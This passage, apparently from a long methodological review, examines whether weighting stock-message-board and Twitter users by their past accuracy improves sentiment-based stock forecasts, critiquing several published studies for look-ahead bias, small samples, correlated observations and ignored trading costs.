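Surprisingly, a one-point gap is easier to detect when the indices disagree less often, because the wins must then be more lopsided. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which applies the same test to AI systems, gives a shortcut for the smallest gap that a study has an 80% chance of detecting:

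smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(disagreement rate / number of days).

With 1,000 days and a 10% disagreement rate, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy gap of 2.8 percentage points. If the weighted index were right on 58 of the 100 days when the two methods disagreed, it would be 1.6 points more accurate, but 100 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 13% of the time. In Chen's test, even the gap between two models with accuracies of 61.20% and 58.45% wasn't significant (p = 0.076).

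Short tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated tests of different sizes and found about 25% power with 500 cases and nearly 80% with 2,000. At 25% power, differences that reach significance are on average about twice their true size.

### Many stocks on the same day

Testing 100 stocks for 250 days gives 25,000 stock-days, but they are not independent. When the market falls, most stocks fall with it, and an index that happened to be bearish that day is right about nearly all of them. Even on ordinary days, stocks that Zhou and colleagues linked by industry or recent correlation moved in the same direction 70–80% of the time.

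The formula for correlated voters applies here too. If the results for any two stocks on the same day have a correlation of 0.1, 100 stocks provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and the 25,000 stock-days provide about as much as 2,300 independent ones. Adding more stocks can never make a single day provide more information than ten independent stocks would.

Ignoring variation that companies share in the same period can make weak evidence look very strong. In *Estimating Standard Errors in Finance Panel Data Sets*, Petersen (2005) simulated 500 companies over ten years, with half of the variation shared by all companies in the same year. The true standard error was about 11 times the usual estimate. In *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026), a study of social media sentiment, one estimate had a t-statistic of 11.7 when the calculation allowed only for correlation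 between repeated observations of the same company. Also allowing for correlation between observations from the same quarter reduced it to 2.2.

A simple remedy is to treat each day as one observation. The researcher subtracts the plain count's wins from the weighted index's wins across all stocks each day, then tests whether the average daily difference is above zero. The test needs many days of data. Petersen found that standard errors clustered by period were 27% too small with five periods but only 1% too small with 100.

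If results on neighbouring days are also related, as they are with horizons longer than a day, the researcher can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole weeks or months. *Accounting for News* (2026) resamples whole calendar quarters because the same companies appear repeatedly, many of them react to the same events, and the periods used to measure results overlap.

### Comparing the same stock-days

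Coverage also affects the comparison. Suppose a weighted index makes a forecast on only 400 of 10,000 stock-days and is right on 240 of them. Its hit rate is 60%, while the plain count's hit rate on all 10,000 is 50%. But if the plain count is right on 236 of the same 400, its hit rate there is 59%, and the weighting adds only one percentage point. Those days may have been easier for everyone to predict, perhaps because the stocks were in a strong trend.

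If the researcher used the plain count on the other 9,600 stock-days, overall accuracy would rise from 50.00% to 50.04%. That is a small gain for anyone who needs a forecast every day, but the 4% could still be useful to a trader, who can choose when to trade.

Zhou and colleagues' experts were 77% accurate and the StockTwits crowd was 48% accurate, but these figures come from different sets of stock-days, so the gap between them doesn't measure the benefit of following experts.

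A second useful comparison lets the plain count skip days too, by testing its accuracy only on the 4% of stock-days when it is furthest from its usual level. Most methods look better when they are judged only on their most confident days. Chen's main model was right on 58.4% of 799 days, and on 72.7% of the 154 days when it predicted a move of at least 1%. It was also right on all three days when it predicted a move of at least 3.5%, but a coin flip would get three out of three right one time in eight.

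### Four measures of success

Researchers may report correlation, directional accuracy, error size or profit, and these measures can rank two indexes differently. Suppose a share's returns over five days are +0.5%, +0.4%, −3.0%, +0.6% and +0.5%. Index A forecasts +0.3% every day. Index B forecasts −0.1%, −0.1%, −1.0%, +0.1% and −0.1%. A trader buys when the forecast is positive and sells short when it is negative, paying 0.05% for each purchase or sale.

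| Measure | Index A | Index B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with returns | Undefined | 0.99 |
| Direction right | 80% | 40% |
| Average error | 0.82 points | 0.84 points |
| Total return before costs | −1.0% | +2.2% |
| Total return after costs | −1.1% | +1.9% |

B gets the direction wrong on three days out of five, but its forecasts are lowest on the day of the big fall. This raises its correlation but not its directional accuracy.

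Error size can also mislead. A bullishness index has to be converted into a probability or a forecast return before anyone can measure its error, because a value of 0.75 is neither a 75% chance of a rise nor a forecast return. Price forecasts often have small errors because prices change little from day to day. Hewamalage and colleagues note that repeating the last price is a strong benchmark for shares, and that a chart of those forecasts follows the real price closely enough to look impressive.

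Trading costs are a stricter test, especially for daily forecasts. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) uses 0.1% per purchase or sale as a central estimate for large and medium-sized American companies. Buying and selling every day at that rate costs 0.2% a day, which adds up over a year to about 50% of the amount invested. A trader who switches from betting on a rise to betting on a fall, or back, on 30% of days pays about 15% a year.

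Strategies that trade less often lose less to trading costs. For a monthly strategy in *Sentiment Feedback in Equity Markets* (2025), costs of 0.1% per trade reduced the Sharpe ratio only from 0.85 to 0.79.

The test should apply the same trading costs to the weighted index and the plain count. A weighted index may change direction more often because its weights change daily, so it can be more accurate than the plain count and still earn less. Measuring what the strategy earns without the signal also helps. In *Integrating Large Language Models and Reinforcement Learning for Sentiment-Driven Quantitative Trading* (2025), a strategy that paid 0.05% per trade returned 1.22% a year with sentiment at full weight and 3.66% without sentiment.

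### Checklist for a published claim

- At the moment of each forecast, did the researchers know the result of every call behind the weights?
- How many versions did they try, and did they choose the final one before looking at the test period?
- Did the plain count use the same posts and the same stock-days, with the same correction for the board's lean?
- What would "always up", "always down" and a simple price rule have scored on those days?
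- Do shuffled weights do clearly worse, even when users swap only with others who have a similar lean?
- On how many days did the two indices disagree, and how many of those did the weighted index win?
- How many separate days does the test cover, and does the margin of error allow for stocks moving together?
- What share of stock-days received a forecast, and what happened on the rest?
- If the claim is about profit, could someone have traded at the prices used, and what remains after costs of 0.1% per trade?

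## Results from studies that weight all users

Most researchers who weight users put the weighted index into a larger model and report the model's accuracy, which doesn't show how much the weights contributed. Only a few compare the weighted index with an equal-weighted one built from the same posts. Some weights measure how often other people share a user's posts, or how much of the user's posting is about stocks, rather than the user's accuracy.

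### Four indices for three Tehran stocks

Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard, who introduced the trust coefficient, collected comments from 1 May to 18 August 2016, a period with at most 79 trading days. They calculated four daily indices for each stock. Index 1 is the plain bullishness index. Index 2 replaces each user's vote with their trust coefficient. Index 3 adds up the strength of the comments' wording instead of counting comments, and Index 4 multiplies each comment's strength by its author's coefficient.

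A comment's strength is the sum of the scores of its words and phrases, divided by the comment's length. Each score measures how much more closely the word or phrase was associated with bullish comments than with bearish ones. Bearish comments should therefore score below zero, so Indices 3 and 4 make sense only if the formula ignores the minus signs.

| Comment | Strength | Author's trust coefficient |
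|---|---|---|
| Bullish | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Bullish | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Bearish | 1.5 | 2.00 |

| Index | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain count | 2 / 3 | 0.67 |
| 2. With trust | 1.83 / 3.83 | 0.48 |
| 3. With strength | 1.5 / 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 4. With strength and trust | 1.17 / 4.17 | 0.28 |

For the bank, Vebmellat, the two indices with trust coefficients correlated more strongly with the closing price and daily return than the two without. For the carmaker, Khodro, the indices without trust coefficients did better. The researchers attribute this to the carmaker attracting many passing users with little history.

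That is plausible, but the labels may also have contributed. The researchers labelled the May and June comments by hand for the bank and the refinery, but not for the carmaker. They calculated the coefficients from June comments, so the carmaker's coefficients probably relied more on a classifier trained on comments about other companies. The classifier's errors would have made good and bad forecasters look more alike.

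The difference between the weighted and unweighted correlations could also be due to chance. A correlation measured over 79 days has a standard error of about 0.11, and Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard report no test of the difference.

Another problem is that the coefficients come from 9 to 30 June, in the middle of the period that the researchers used to measure correlations and fit their models. The index therefore used weights for May and early June that nobody could have known at the time, and from 9 to 30 June it gave extra weight to users because they were right on those same days.

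Weighting users by their accuracy on the same days used to judge the index can make it look accurate when nobody has any skill. If 100 users predict by tossing a coin every day for 15 days, and each user's weight is their hit rate over those days, the weighted majority will be right on about 74% of them, compared with about half for a plain majority. If the weighting doesn't affect the other 56 days of a 71-day fitting period, the index will still appear to be right 55% of the time.

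The overlap favours the weighted indices, at least for next-day returns, so the bank's result is less impressive. The carmaker's result is a little more informative, because the weighted indices did worse there despite this advantage.

### What the weights added to the forecasts

Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard then tried to improve on baseline models that used only past prices or returns. They added comment data when it correlated with the stock's figures and passed a Granger test, which checks whether one series' past values help predict another. They built the models on 90% of the data and tested them on the other 10%.

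| Stock and target | Comment data in the final model | Direction accuracy, baseline | Direction accuracy, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, closing price | Comments plus likes | 20% | 60% |
| Bank, daily return | Comments plus likes; Index 4 from five days earlier | 80% | 80% |
| Refinery, closing price | Comments plus likes | 28% | 71% |
| Refinery, daily return | Comments plus likes; Index 3 from two days earlier | 87.5% | 75% |
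| Carmaker, both | None passed the tests | – | – |

Only one of these models included a trust-weighted index, and its direction accuracy stayed the same. The two large improvements came from models that used only the number of comments and likes, not sentiment.

All of these percentages seem to come from very small tests. The bank's percentages are multiples of 20%, the refinery's price results match two and five out of seven, and its return results match seven and six out of eight. That suggests five to eight test days, which fits 10% of a 79-day sample. The paper also mentions tenfold cross-validation, which would test the model on every day in the sample, but that would be unlikely to produce such simple fractions. Random guessing has a 19% chance of being right at least four times out of five.

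Bad baselines also account for much of the large improvements. If the bank's baseline was right on one day out of five, predicting the opposite every day would have been right on the other four, unless the price was flat, compared with three for the final model. For the refinery's price, predicting the opposite of the baseline would have matched the final model.

The researchers counted a forecast as correct if it changed in the same direction as the real figure from one day to the next. For the bank's return, a fall from +2% to +1% therefore counts as a move down, although the price rose on both days. This means the 80% for the bank's return doesn't measure how often the model correctly predicted whether the price would rise.

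The equation for the bank's return is

forecast return = 0.0002 × (comments + likes one day earlier) − 0.0014 × (Index 4 five days earlier).

The minus sign means that bullish comments from trusted users were followed by slightly lower returns five trading days later. If the index moved from 0 (everyone bearish) to 1 (everyone bullish), the forecast would fall by only 0.14 percentage points, about as much as if the board lost seven comments or likes.

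The equation as printed has no constant, so whenever a day has ten or more comments and likes, it forecasts a rise for the next day regardless of the index's value. The bank and the refinery together drew 8,373 labelled comments in May and June, or about 69 a day for each stock, not counting likes. On a normal day, therefore, the trust coefficients could not have changed the model's forecast of whether the price would rise or fall.

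The final model reduced the bank's average percentage error from 143.3% to 95.7%. But a forecast of zero return every day has an error of 100% on this measure, because it always misses by the full size of the return, so the model was only slightly better than predicting no change. The researchers also added the comment count and Index 4 at the same time and dropped the previous day's return, so we can't tell whether the weights caused the improvement. A direct test would have replaced Index 4 with Index 3 in the same equation.

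Even the five-day relationship may be a coincidence. The researchers compared six comment measures with price and return for three stocks. If they checked only lags of one to six days, they would have calculated 216 correlations, and about 11 would look significant at the 5% level even if none were real. The Granger test would remove some of these, but it used data from the same short period.

*TM-vector* (2023) uses track records without turning them into weights. It scores each tweet as +1 if its author was right about the stock and −1 if not, then gives a forecasting model separate totals of the user's right and wrong calls up to the previous day. Unlike a single hit rate, these totals distinguish 60 right calls out of 100 from 6 out of 10, so the model can learn to rely more on the longer record. But because the totals are built into the model, its overall accuracy doesn't show how much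 they contributed. Measuring that would require running the same model without them.

### Weights that reward recent success

Some of the earliest work on weighting posters by past accuracy seemed promising. In 2006, Bin Gu, Prabhudev Konana and three colleagues presented a workshop paper on stock message boards, in which they weighted posters using the exponential averages mentioned earlier. Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard summarise it as showing that accounting for posters' reputations made a model more accurate.

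*Predictive Value of Stock Message Board Sentiments* (Gu, Konana and colleagues, 2008), a later paper by the same five researchers, points the other way. It found that bullish sentiment had a negative but insignificant relationship with abnormal (market-adjusted) returns over the next two weeks, and a significantly negative one in the third. The relationship was even more negative for people who had correctly predicted the stock's recent movements, so giving them more weight would have made a bullish index a worse guide to rising prices.

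The 2008 paper replaces an earlier version with the same title, in which the researchers had found a coding error. Their note doesn't mention the workshop paper, so we don't know whether the error affected that paper too.

Gu and colleagues explain the result as overreaction. Investors push the price too far in response to news, and it later falls back. People who have just been right by luck are more likely to overreact, perhaps because success makes them overconfident.

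A simpler explanation requires no change in anyone's behaviour. An example is a board where 75 users always predict a rise, 25 always predict a fall, and each user is weighted by their hit rate over the past five days.

| Past five days | Bulls' hit rate | Bears' hit rate | Plain count | Weighted index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price rose on four | 80% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Price rose on one | 20% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.43 |

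The weighted index has swung from 0.92 to 0.43 although nobody on this board has changed their mind, so the swing reflects only what the price did last week. If shares that have risen sharply tend to fall back over the next few weeks, the weighted index will be negatively related to later returns, while the plain count will be unrelated to them.

We could test the two explanations by comparing stocks with similar recent returns. If the sentiment of recently correct users still predicts lower returns among those stocks, recent returns don't fully explain the relationship, and overreaction becomes more likely. If the relationship disappears, the weights were probably just reflecting recent returns.

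The timing offers only limited evidence about whether prices overreacted. If they did, they would first move too far in the direction people predict. Sentiment already had a slightly negative relationship with returns in the first two weeks, so any overshoot must have happened before or while people were posting. That would fit the evidence that rising prices make message boards more bullish. Also, if three separate weeks are each tested at the 5% level, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will look significant by chance alone.

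A reliable negative relationship would still be useful, since a trader could bet against sentiment. Gu and colleagues bought stocks with low sentiment and sold stocks with high sentiment, and earned between 0.44% and 0.66% a week. Replacing every holding each week would take four trades (closing and reopening both the long and short sides), which at 0.1% per trade would cost 0.4% a week. Slower turnover would cost less. The profit comes from betting against sentiment over weeks, which differs from predicting the next day's price.

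Bissattini and Christodoulou also weight posters on Yahoo's boards by their recent success. Every day, their program compares each poster's prediction with the stock's later return minus the market's, then raises the poster's weight if the prediction was correct and lowers it if it was wrong. They use only posts that the posters tagged themselves, which avoids classifier errors. Even with the market's return subtracted, bullish posters can still gain weight when their stock beats the market for a while.

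The researchers list two advantages. Uninformed authors should keep weights close to zero, and exponential smoothing should stop an occasional lucky prediction from raising a weight much. They present these as properties of the design, without figures for an equal-weighted index, but we can check them with a simple version of the method:

new weight = 0.95 × old weight + 0.05 × result,

where the result is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Someone who is right 55% of the time will have an average weight of 0.10. Someone who guesses will have an average weight of zero, but it will wander, with a standard deviation of 0.16. At any moment, roughly a quarter of the guessers will have a weight above 0.10.

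One lucky prediction adds only 0.05 to a new author's weight, as intended, but ten correct predictions in a row would raise it to 0.40, four times the average for a forecaster who really is right 55% of the time. Slower smoothing, with factors of 0.99 and 0.01, would leave only about 8% of guessers above 0.10 at any moment, but a good newcomer would need 69 predictions to get halfway to the weight they deserve.

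### Weights based on topic and popularity

*It Is an Equal Failing to Trust Everyone and to Trust Nobody* (Huang, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Barber, 2021) compared weighted with equal-weighted sentiment and found that every weighted version did better. However, its "trust filters" do not account for whether a user's past predictions were right.

The study used a 1% sample of tweets from November 2015 to April 2016, which included 31,308 tweets about shares, posted by 9,324 users. It gave each user four scores.

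| Score | What raises it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A large share of the user's tweets are about stocks | Topic |
| Experience | That share is close to the average user's | Topic |
| Reputation | Retweets, especially from users whom others retweet | Popularity |
| Authority | Retweets from "hubs", who retweet other authoritative users | Popularity |

The researchers updated the scores each month from the previous month's tweets, so the weights used no future information. For each of 507 stocks, the strategy bought $100 of shares when the day's weighted sentiment was positive, sold them when it was negative, and otherwise did nothing. One set of tests began with every stock in the portfolio, and another began with none. A third set repeated the first but measured sentiment with MeaningCloud, a commercial program, using the researchers' own list of positive and negative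 words.

| Strategy | Start with all stocks | Start with none | Start with all, MeaningCloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.68% | 2.81% | 0.95% |
| Expertise | 1.53% | 3.48% | 1.01% |
| Experience | 1.75% | 3.70% | 1.01% |
| Reputation | 1.14% | 3.52% | 1.38% |
| Authority | 1.38% | 4.26% | 1.23% |
| Buy and hold | 1.35% | 1.35% | 1.35% |

The filters beat equal weights in all twelve comparisons. These are weaker evidence than twelve independent results, because they all cover the same six months and mostly the same tweets. The gains range from 0.06 to 1.45 percentage points before trading costs. With MeaningCloud, only Reputation did better than holding all the shares, and only by 0.03 points.

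Starting without shares raised the equal-weighted return by 2.13 points, a larger effect than any filter had. This was probably because the market fell sharply during the period and the strategy bought many of its shares after prices had dropped. An investor who bought everything at the start was down 12.73% at the worst point. A filter that delayed purchases could have increased returns for the same reason, even if it did not identify the more accurate users.

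Experience's top result in the first test is also surprising, because its scores are nearly equal. A user whose share of stock tweets is ten percentage points from the average still gets 0.9 out of 1. Weights this similar rarely overturn a majority, but they can break ties. If one user is bullish with a weight of 0.95 and another is bearish with 0.93, the total is slightly positive and the strategy buys, whereas with equal weights it would have done nothing.

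Weighted and equal votes probably often led to the same trade, because the sample had only about one tweet per stock every three days. When only one user has an opinion about a stock, any positive weight gives the same result as an equal vote. Authority weighting worked differently because it gave 89% of users a weight of zero, so it mostly selected which users counted.

Huang and colleagues also examined the returns from following one user at a time. Users with an Authority score above zero produced an average return 22 times as high as those with a score of zero, but the second group's average return was so close to zero that the ratio means little. Huang and colleagues report no margin of error. In a much larger study, Kakhbod and colleagues found that StockTwits users with more followers were less likely to be skilled. A retweet may be a better sign of skill than a follower, since it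 endorses a particular post, but people also retweet posts that are exciting or already popular.

Running the same strategy with the scores shuffled among users would show whether it mattered which user got which weight. Adding a fifth filter based on past accuracy would also help. Without one, we can't tell from the study whether popular users were better forecasters or whether the filters merely changed the timing of the trades.

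*Exploiting Investors Social Network for Stock Prediction in China's Market* (2018) applies a similar approach to posts on Xueqiu, a Chinese social network for investors. It builds a network of who forwards whose posts and assigns users different degrees of authority. The resulting sentiment index is one input to a model that also uses price, trading volume, turnover, the price-to-earnings ratio and links between stocks. As with the Texas scores, a user with entertaining posts could gain authority even if their predictions were wrong.

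### Weighted and unweighted results compared

*TwitterPaul* (2012) is one of the cleaner tests of accuracy weights because it used sports results, which are easier to score than share prices. It collected predictions about games from Twitter and gave more weight to people with more accurate histories. None of the weighting schemes did significantly better than equal votes. Past predictions made more difference when the researchers judged the forecasts against the final results than when they compared the forecasts with a prediction market. Forecasts that used weights learned by a statistical model came closest to the market's probabilities, but predicted the results about as well as equal votes did.

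The table includes only studies that compared weighted results with unweighted ones, or recently accurate users with the rest. The returns are for six months.

| Study and measure | Basis of the weights | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard, correlations for the bank | Past accuracy | Weaker | Stronger |
| Hatefi Ghahfarrokhi and Shamsfard, correlations for the carmaker | Past accuracy | Stronger | Weaker |
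| Gu and colleagues, link with later returns | Recent accuracy | Negative | More negative for recently correct users |
| *TwitterPaul*, error in predicting games | Past accuracy | About the same | No significant edge |
| Huang and colleagues, starting with all stocks | Topic | 0.68% | 1.53% to 1.75% |
| Huang and colleagues, starting with all stocks | Popularity | 0.68% | 1.14% to 1.38% |
| Huang and colleagues, starting with none | Topic | 2.81% | 3.48% to 3.70% |
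| Huang and colleagues, starting with none | Popularity | 2.81% | 3.52% to 4.26% |
| Huang and colleagues, MeaningCloud | Topic | 0.95% | 1.01% |
| Huang and colleagues, MeaningCloud | Popularity | 0.95% | 1.23% to 1.38% |

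## Results from studies that follow only selected users

Following only a few chosen users is an extreme form of weighting, in which the chosen users get a weight of 1, any inverse experts get −1, and everyone else gets 0. If none of the chosen users has posted about a stock that day, there is no forecast for it.

Ignoring less accurate users can make predictions worse. Suppose 25 users independently predict a stock's direction, and one is right 60% of the time while the other 24 are right 54% of the time. A simple majority of all 25 is right about 66% of the time, compared with 60% for the best user alone. Weighting each vote by the log-odds of that user's accuracy raises the group's accuracy to about 67%. Selection works better when most of the other users are guessing or copying one another, as many people on stock boards seem to be.

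Following only selected users also reduces the number of stocks covered. Thirty experts who each post about one stock a day can cover at most 30 stocks a day, or 5% of a list of 600.

### CAPS members with high recent returns

Hill and Ready-Campbell followed the CAPS members whose recent picks had made the most money. A member's score was the product of the one-day returns on all their picks over a recent period, with returns reversed for "underperform" picks. The strategy divided its money equally among the top members, then equally among each member's picks. It acted on picks after a one-day delay and excluded those whose results weren't yet known.

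A genetic algorithm chose the settings. It starts with many combinations, keeps those that do best on past data, and mixes and randomly alters them to produce new ones. Averaged over three training samples, the chosen settings were about 43 members, 61 days of picks, and a new ranking about every two days.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, January–May 2008 | Sharpe ratio, June–December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
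| Selected members | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| Simple rule using only the latest picks | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Whole crowd | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| S&P 500 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The researchers adjusted the settings on the first period and tested them on the second. The selected members had by far the highest ratio in both periods.

The Sharpe ratios for the crowd and the S&P 500 in the test can't be right, because both lost heavily and their ratios should be negative. Elsewhere in the paper they are −0.101 and −0.077, which look like daily ratios. An index that lost 35.5% over those months, with daily swings of a little over 3%, would have a daily ratio of about −0.08 and an annual one of about −1.2. The selected members' ratio of 0.87 is probably annual, because a daily ratio that high would mean an annual one of nearly 14. If so, the selected members beat the crowd by even more than the table suggests.

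But the test covered only 145 trading days, which gives the annual Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 1.3. The result of 0.87 is therefore less than one standard error above zero. The three test samples don't reduce this uncertainty much, because each was a random quarter of the same picks from the same months.

The checks with random members and shuffled picks, described earlier, are more reassuring. With the real rankings, performance peaked at roughly 40 to 50 members and fell as more were added. In the random versions, the number of members followed made no consistent difference.

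The rankings may have rewarded members for predicting underperformance in a falling market rather than for skill at picking stocks. When a market falls for months, these members have the best recent returns, and their next picks also do well if the fall continues. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how much the strategy relied on them. In one place, it reports that the strategy's mix of picks resembled the crowd's, with 78% predicting outperformance. In another, it reports that only 20% to 25% of the strategy's positions were bets on a rise. If the second account is correct, the falling market could explain much of the profit.

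The strategy also beat the S&P 500 in 2009, when the index gained about 23%. A permanent preference for bearish users can't explain that, but the ranking could have shifted toward bullish users as their recent returns improved. Comparing each pick with the market's return would have helped separate stock-picking from this kind of trend-following.

The scoring rule also favours members who make many picks, because it multiplies returns together. A member with 100 picks that gain 0.5% each scores 1.65, while a member with ten picks that gain 2% each scores 1.22. The selected members made an average of 302 picks, compared with 32 for the rest. However, following the 50 most prolific members did poorly, so activity alone doesn't explain the result.

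Hill and Ready-Campbell also found that some members appeared on the expert list far more often than others, and took this as evidence that expertise wasn't random. This evidence is weak because consecutive daily rankings share 60 of their 61 days of picks, so one lucky week can keep a member on the list for two months.

### A year's hit rate compared with recent returns

The year-long ranking mentioned earlier scored members by hit rate, judging each pick about 40 trading days after it was made. When Hill and Ready-Campbell held each stock until the end of the following year, higher-ranked members earned no more than lower-ranked ones.

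A hybrid strategy kept the year-long ranking but held each stock for only one day. It did better than holding until the end of the year but worse than ranking by recent returns. The shorter holding period therefore seems to explain part of the difference between those two strategies, and the age or type of record may explain the rest.

None of these results includes trading costs. At 0.1% per purchase or sale, replacing the whole portfolio every 1.9 days would cost about 27% a year. Hill and Ready-Campbell report an annual alpha of 28.12% for at least one version of the strategy, so these costs would wipe out almost all of it. Real costs might well have been higher, since the strategy could choose from 7,142 stocks, many of them tiny, and had to borrow shares to bet on falling prices.

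### StockTwits users who passed a significance test

Bar-Haim and colleagues started with 340,000 StockTwits posts that each named exactly one stock. They identified experts using posts from April to the start of November 2010, then followed those experts from 14 December 2010 to 3 February 2011. A user qualified as an expert if their bullish posts were right more often than the base rate, by enough to pass the chi-square test described earlier. Such a post counted as right if the stock's opening price did not fall between the next day and the day after.

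In the later period, 51.4% of all posts were right by this standard, so picking posts at random would have done equally well. A program trained on everyone's posts reached about 52%.

One study tried two ways of deciding which posts were bullish. One method counted only posts in which users reported buying a stock, on the theory that people who have spent money on a stock mean what they say about it. Ten users qualified as experts, and 95 of their 173 later posts (54.9%) were right, which is less than one standard error above 51.4%. Without the 12 posts from the bottom of the ranking, only three of which were right, the figure is 57.1%.

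The other approach trained a separate program for each user to learn which of that person's words tended to come before gains or losses of at least 3%. Such a program can be useful even when the user's opinions are worthless. If someone tends to write "rocking" just before a stock falls, the program learns to treat the word as a sign of a fall. The results therefore measure how informative a user's posts were rather than how often the user was right.

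The researchers ranked users by how strong the evidence for each was in the earlier data. They report the later results as running totals, so subtracting each total from the next gives the results for separate groups.

| Users, by earlier rank | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 46 | 65.4% |
| 2 to 16 | 400 | 389 | 50.7% |
| 17 | 188 | 129 | 59.3% |
| 18 to 20 | 45 | 27 | 62.5% |
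| All 20 | 720 | 591 | 54.9% |

Together, the 20 users beat the program that followed all users by about three percentage points, but two of them accounted for most of that advantage. Posts by the users ranked second to sixteenth did no better than random posts.

The top user is a promising case because the ranking put that person first before the test began. The seventeenth user's result is harder to interpret. The other users may also have had some skill, since removing the best performers from any group makes the rest look worse. But an index built on these 20 users would have depended heavily on whether one or two of them kept posting.

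Bar-Haim and colleagues calculate that a result as good as 54.9% would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.011). Their calculation treats all 1,311 posts as independent, but the test lasted only about 36 trading days. If the results of posts on the same day had a correlation of 0.1, the posts would carry about as much information as 290 independent ones, and 54.9% would be only 1.2 standard errors above the base rate.

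The posts made up just over 1% of those in the test period. Like the CAPS strategy, this method appeared to do better than the crowd, but there were too few separate days to show that the difference would last.

### Simulated profits, influence and comments

In *Winning by Following the Winners*, Liao, Shah and Makrehchi (2014) simulated trades based on people's Twitter recommendations, scored each person by the results, and combined the opinions of those who had beaten the market. Zhou and colleagues, who later tested the method on StockTwits, describe it as judging people on a fixed number of past posts, such as ten.

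With only ten posts, about 5.5% of people who guess by tossing a coin will get at least eight right. Scoring by profit doesn't solve the problem, since one large price move can decide the result of ten trades.

Influence is easier to measure than past accuracy because it requires no price data. In *Stock Prediction using Social Media Analysis*, Coyne planned to score users by influence and add those scores to a model that predicts prices. Coyne and colleagues later tried to identify "smart users" with a 2017 model, which came third for next-day accuracy in the StockTwits comparison by Zhou and colleagues.

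Wang and colleagues compared selecting StockTwits and SeekingAlpha authors by past results with selecting them by popularity. They first ranked authors by the average return in the week after each article or message. For the authors with the best results in 2013, the correlation between their opinions and later price moves in that same year was about 0.4, which the researchers translate into roughly 75% accuracy.

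Nobody could have identified those authors in advance. When the researchers instead chose authors by their 2012 results, the correlation in 2013 fell to about 0.12 on SeekingAlpha. That corresponds to about 56% accuracy if opinions are evenly split between bullish and bearish and prices rise as often as they fall. On StockTwits, no authors predicted prices consistently from one period to the next.

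SeekingAlpha may have had an advantage because its content was already partly selected. Its editors vet the articles, and its 8,783 authors are a tiny share of its millions of registered users, whereas anyone can post on StockTwits.

The researchers then simulated a portfolio of 500 stocks that the previous year's top authors had mentioned. Each week they sold any stock on which those authors had turned negative and bought it back if the authors' mood improved. They tried ranking authors by average return and by the number of comments their posts received.

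| Site and period | Authors with most comments | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| SeekingAlpha, 2006–2014 | 108% | 47.8% |
| StockTwits, 2010–2014 | 54.5% | 64.1% |

Ranking by total comments gave the highest return on both sites, ahead of ranking by past results. On SeekingAlpha it earned about 9.6% a year, compared with 5.0% for the index, before dividends and trading costs. On StockTwits it earned less than the index.

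The SeekingAlpha result is encouraging for finding good authors, but it provides little evidence about whether weighting by accuracy works, because comments may reflect an article's quality, the author's fame, or interest in a popular stock. The comparison with the S&P 500 also doesn't isolate the value of selecting authors. The 500 stocks may have been riskier than the index or from smaller companies, and either could have raised the return in those years. A better comparison would have been with the same strategy run on 500 stocks mentioned by randomly chosen authors.

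Betting on falls as well as rises increased the SeekingAlpha returns only a little, but on CAPS nearly all the useful information was in the negative picks. The sites differ in many ways, including who writes for them, so a rule that works on one may need to be tested again on the other.

### Removing users who are usually wrong

Bouadjenek and colleagues excluded the worst users instead of following the best. They reversed the score described earlier, so that users scored high if stocks tended to underperform the S&P 500 after their bullish calls and outperform it after their bearish calls. They calculated this score for horizons of up to 40 trading days.

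They then took the 200 users with the best records and the 200 with the worst, and trained a program to tell them apart by their writing. It was right about 78% of the time overall, and 88% of the time when it labelled a user as consistently wrong.

Users with good records wrote conversationally and often swore, while those with bad records used company names, stock abbreviations and symbols such as the trademark sign. The researchers suspect that many of the users with bad records were bots, but they had no way to check.

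Because the program uses language, it can assess new users with no track record. But it was trained on the two extremes, and most users are in between, so the 88% doesn't measure how many ordinary users it would wrongly exclude.

To test the filter, the researchers used the ratio of bullish to bearish tags to predict whether stocks would beat the S&P 500, with and without the users the program had flagged. They did this on data they had not used to train the filter.

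| Horizon | All users | Flagged users removed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 20 trading days | Slightly better than guessing | Slightly better again |
| About 20 to 40 trading days | No better than guessing | Slightly better than guessing |
| Beyond about 40 trading days | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |

Removing the flagged users roughly doubled the horizon over which tags were useful. However, accuracy improved only slightly, and all the results were between about 49% and 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

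The test covered 18 months, or only about nine separate 40-day periods. Because it used hundreds of stocks and market-adjusted returns, it provides stronger evidence than nine observations would, but a few unusual months could still account for the result at the longer horizon.

If the excluded accounts were bots, the benefit may have come from removing bots rather than from identifying bad forecasters. Removing bot-like accounts regardless of their past accuracy, or removing the same number of users at random, would help distinguish these explanations.

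### The 77% result

Zhou and colleagues report the most impressive figure. Under their rule, a user must meet two conditions on the day of a call.

| | Expert | Inverse expert |
|---|---|---|
| Last 20 posts, covering at least five days | At least 80% right | At most 20% right |
| All posts in the past two years | At least 65% right | At most 35% right |
| How the method uses the call | Follows it | Reverses it |

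The method predicted the next day's direction correctly 77.26% of the time, while the plain count was correct 47.63% of the time on the days when it showed a clear consensus. The experts covered about 4% of stock-days. The method's accuracy fell at horizons of three and seven days but remained well above that of the other methods.

The researchers tested four earlier methods on the same site: MFN and the methods of Liao and colleagues, Coyne and colleagues, and Bouadjenek and colleagues. They report that their own method's accuracy was 18% higher than that of Bouadjenek and colleagues' method, which came second, and 21% higher than that of Coyne and colleagues' method. Those two earlier methods were right about 59% and 56% of the time if the differences are in percentage points, or about 65% and 64% of the time if they are relative improvements.

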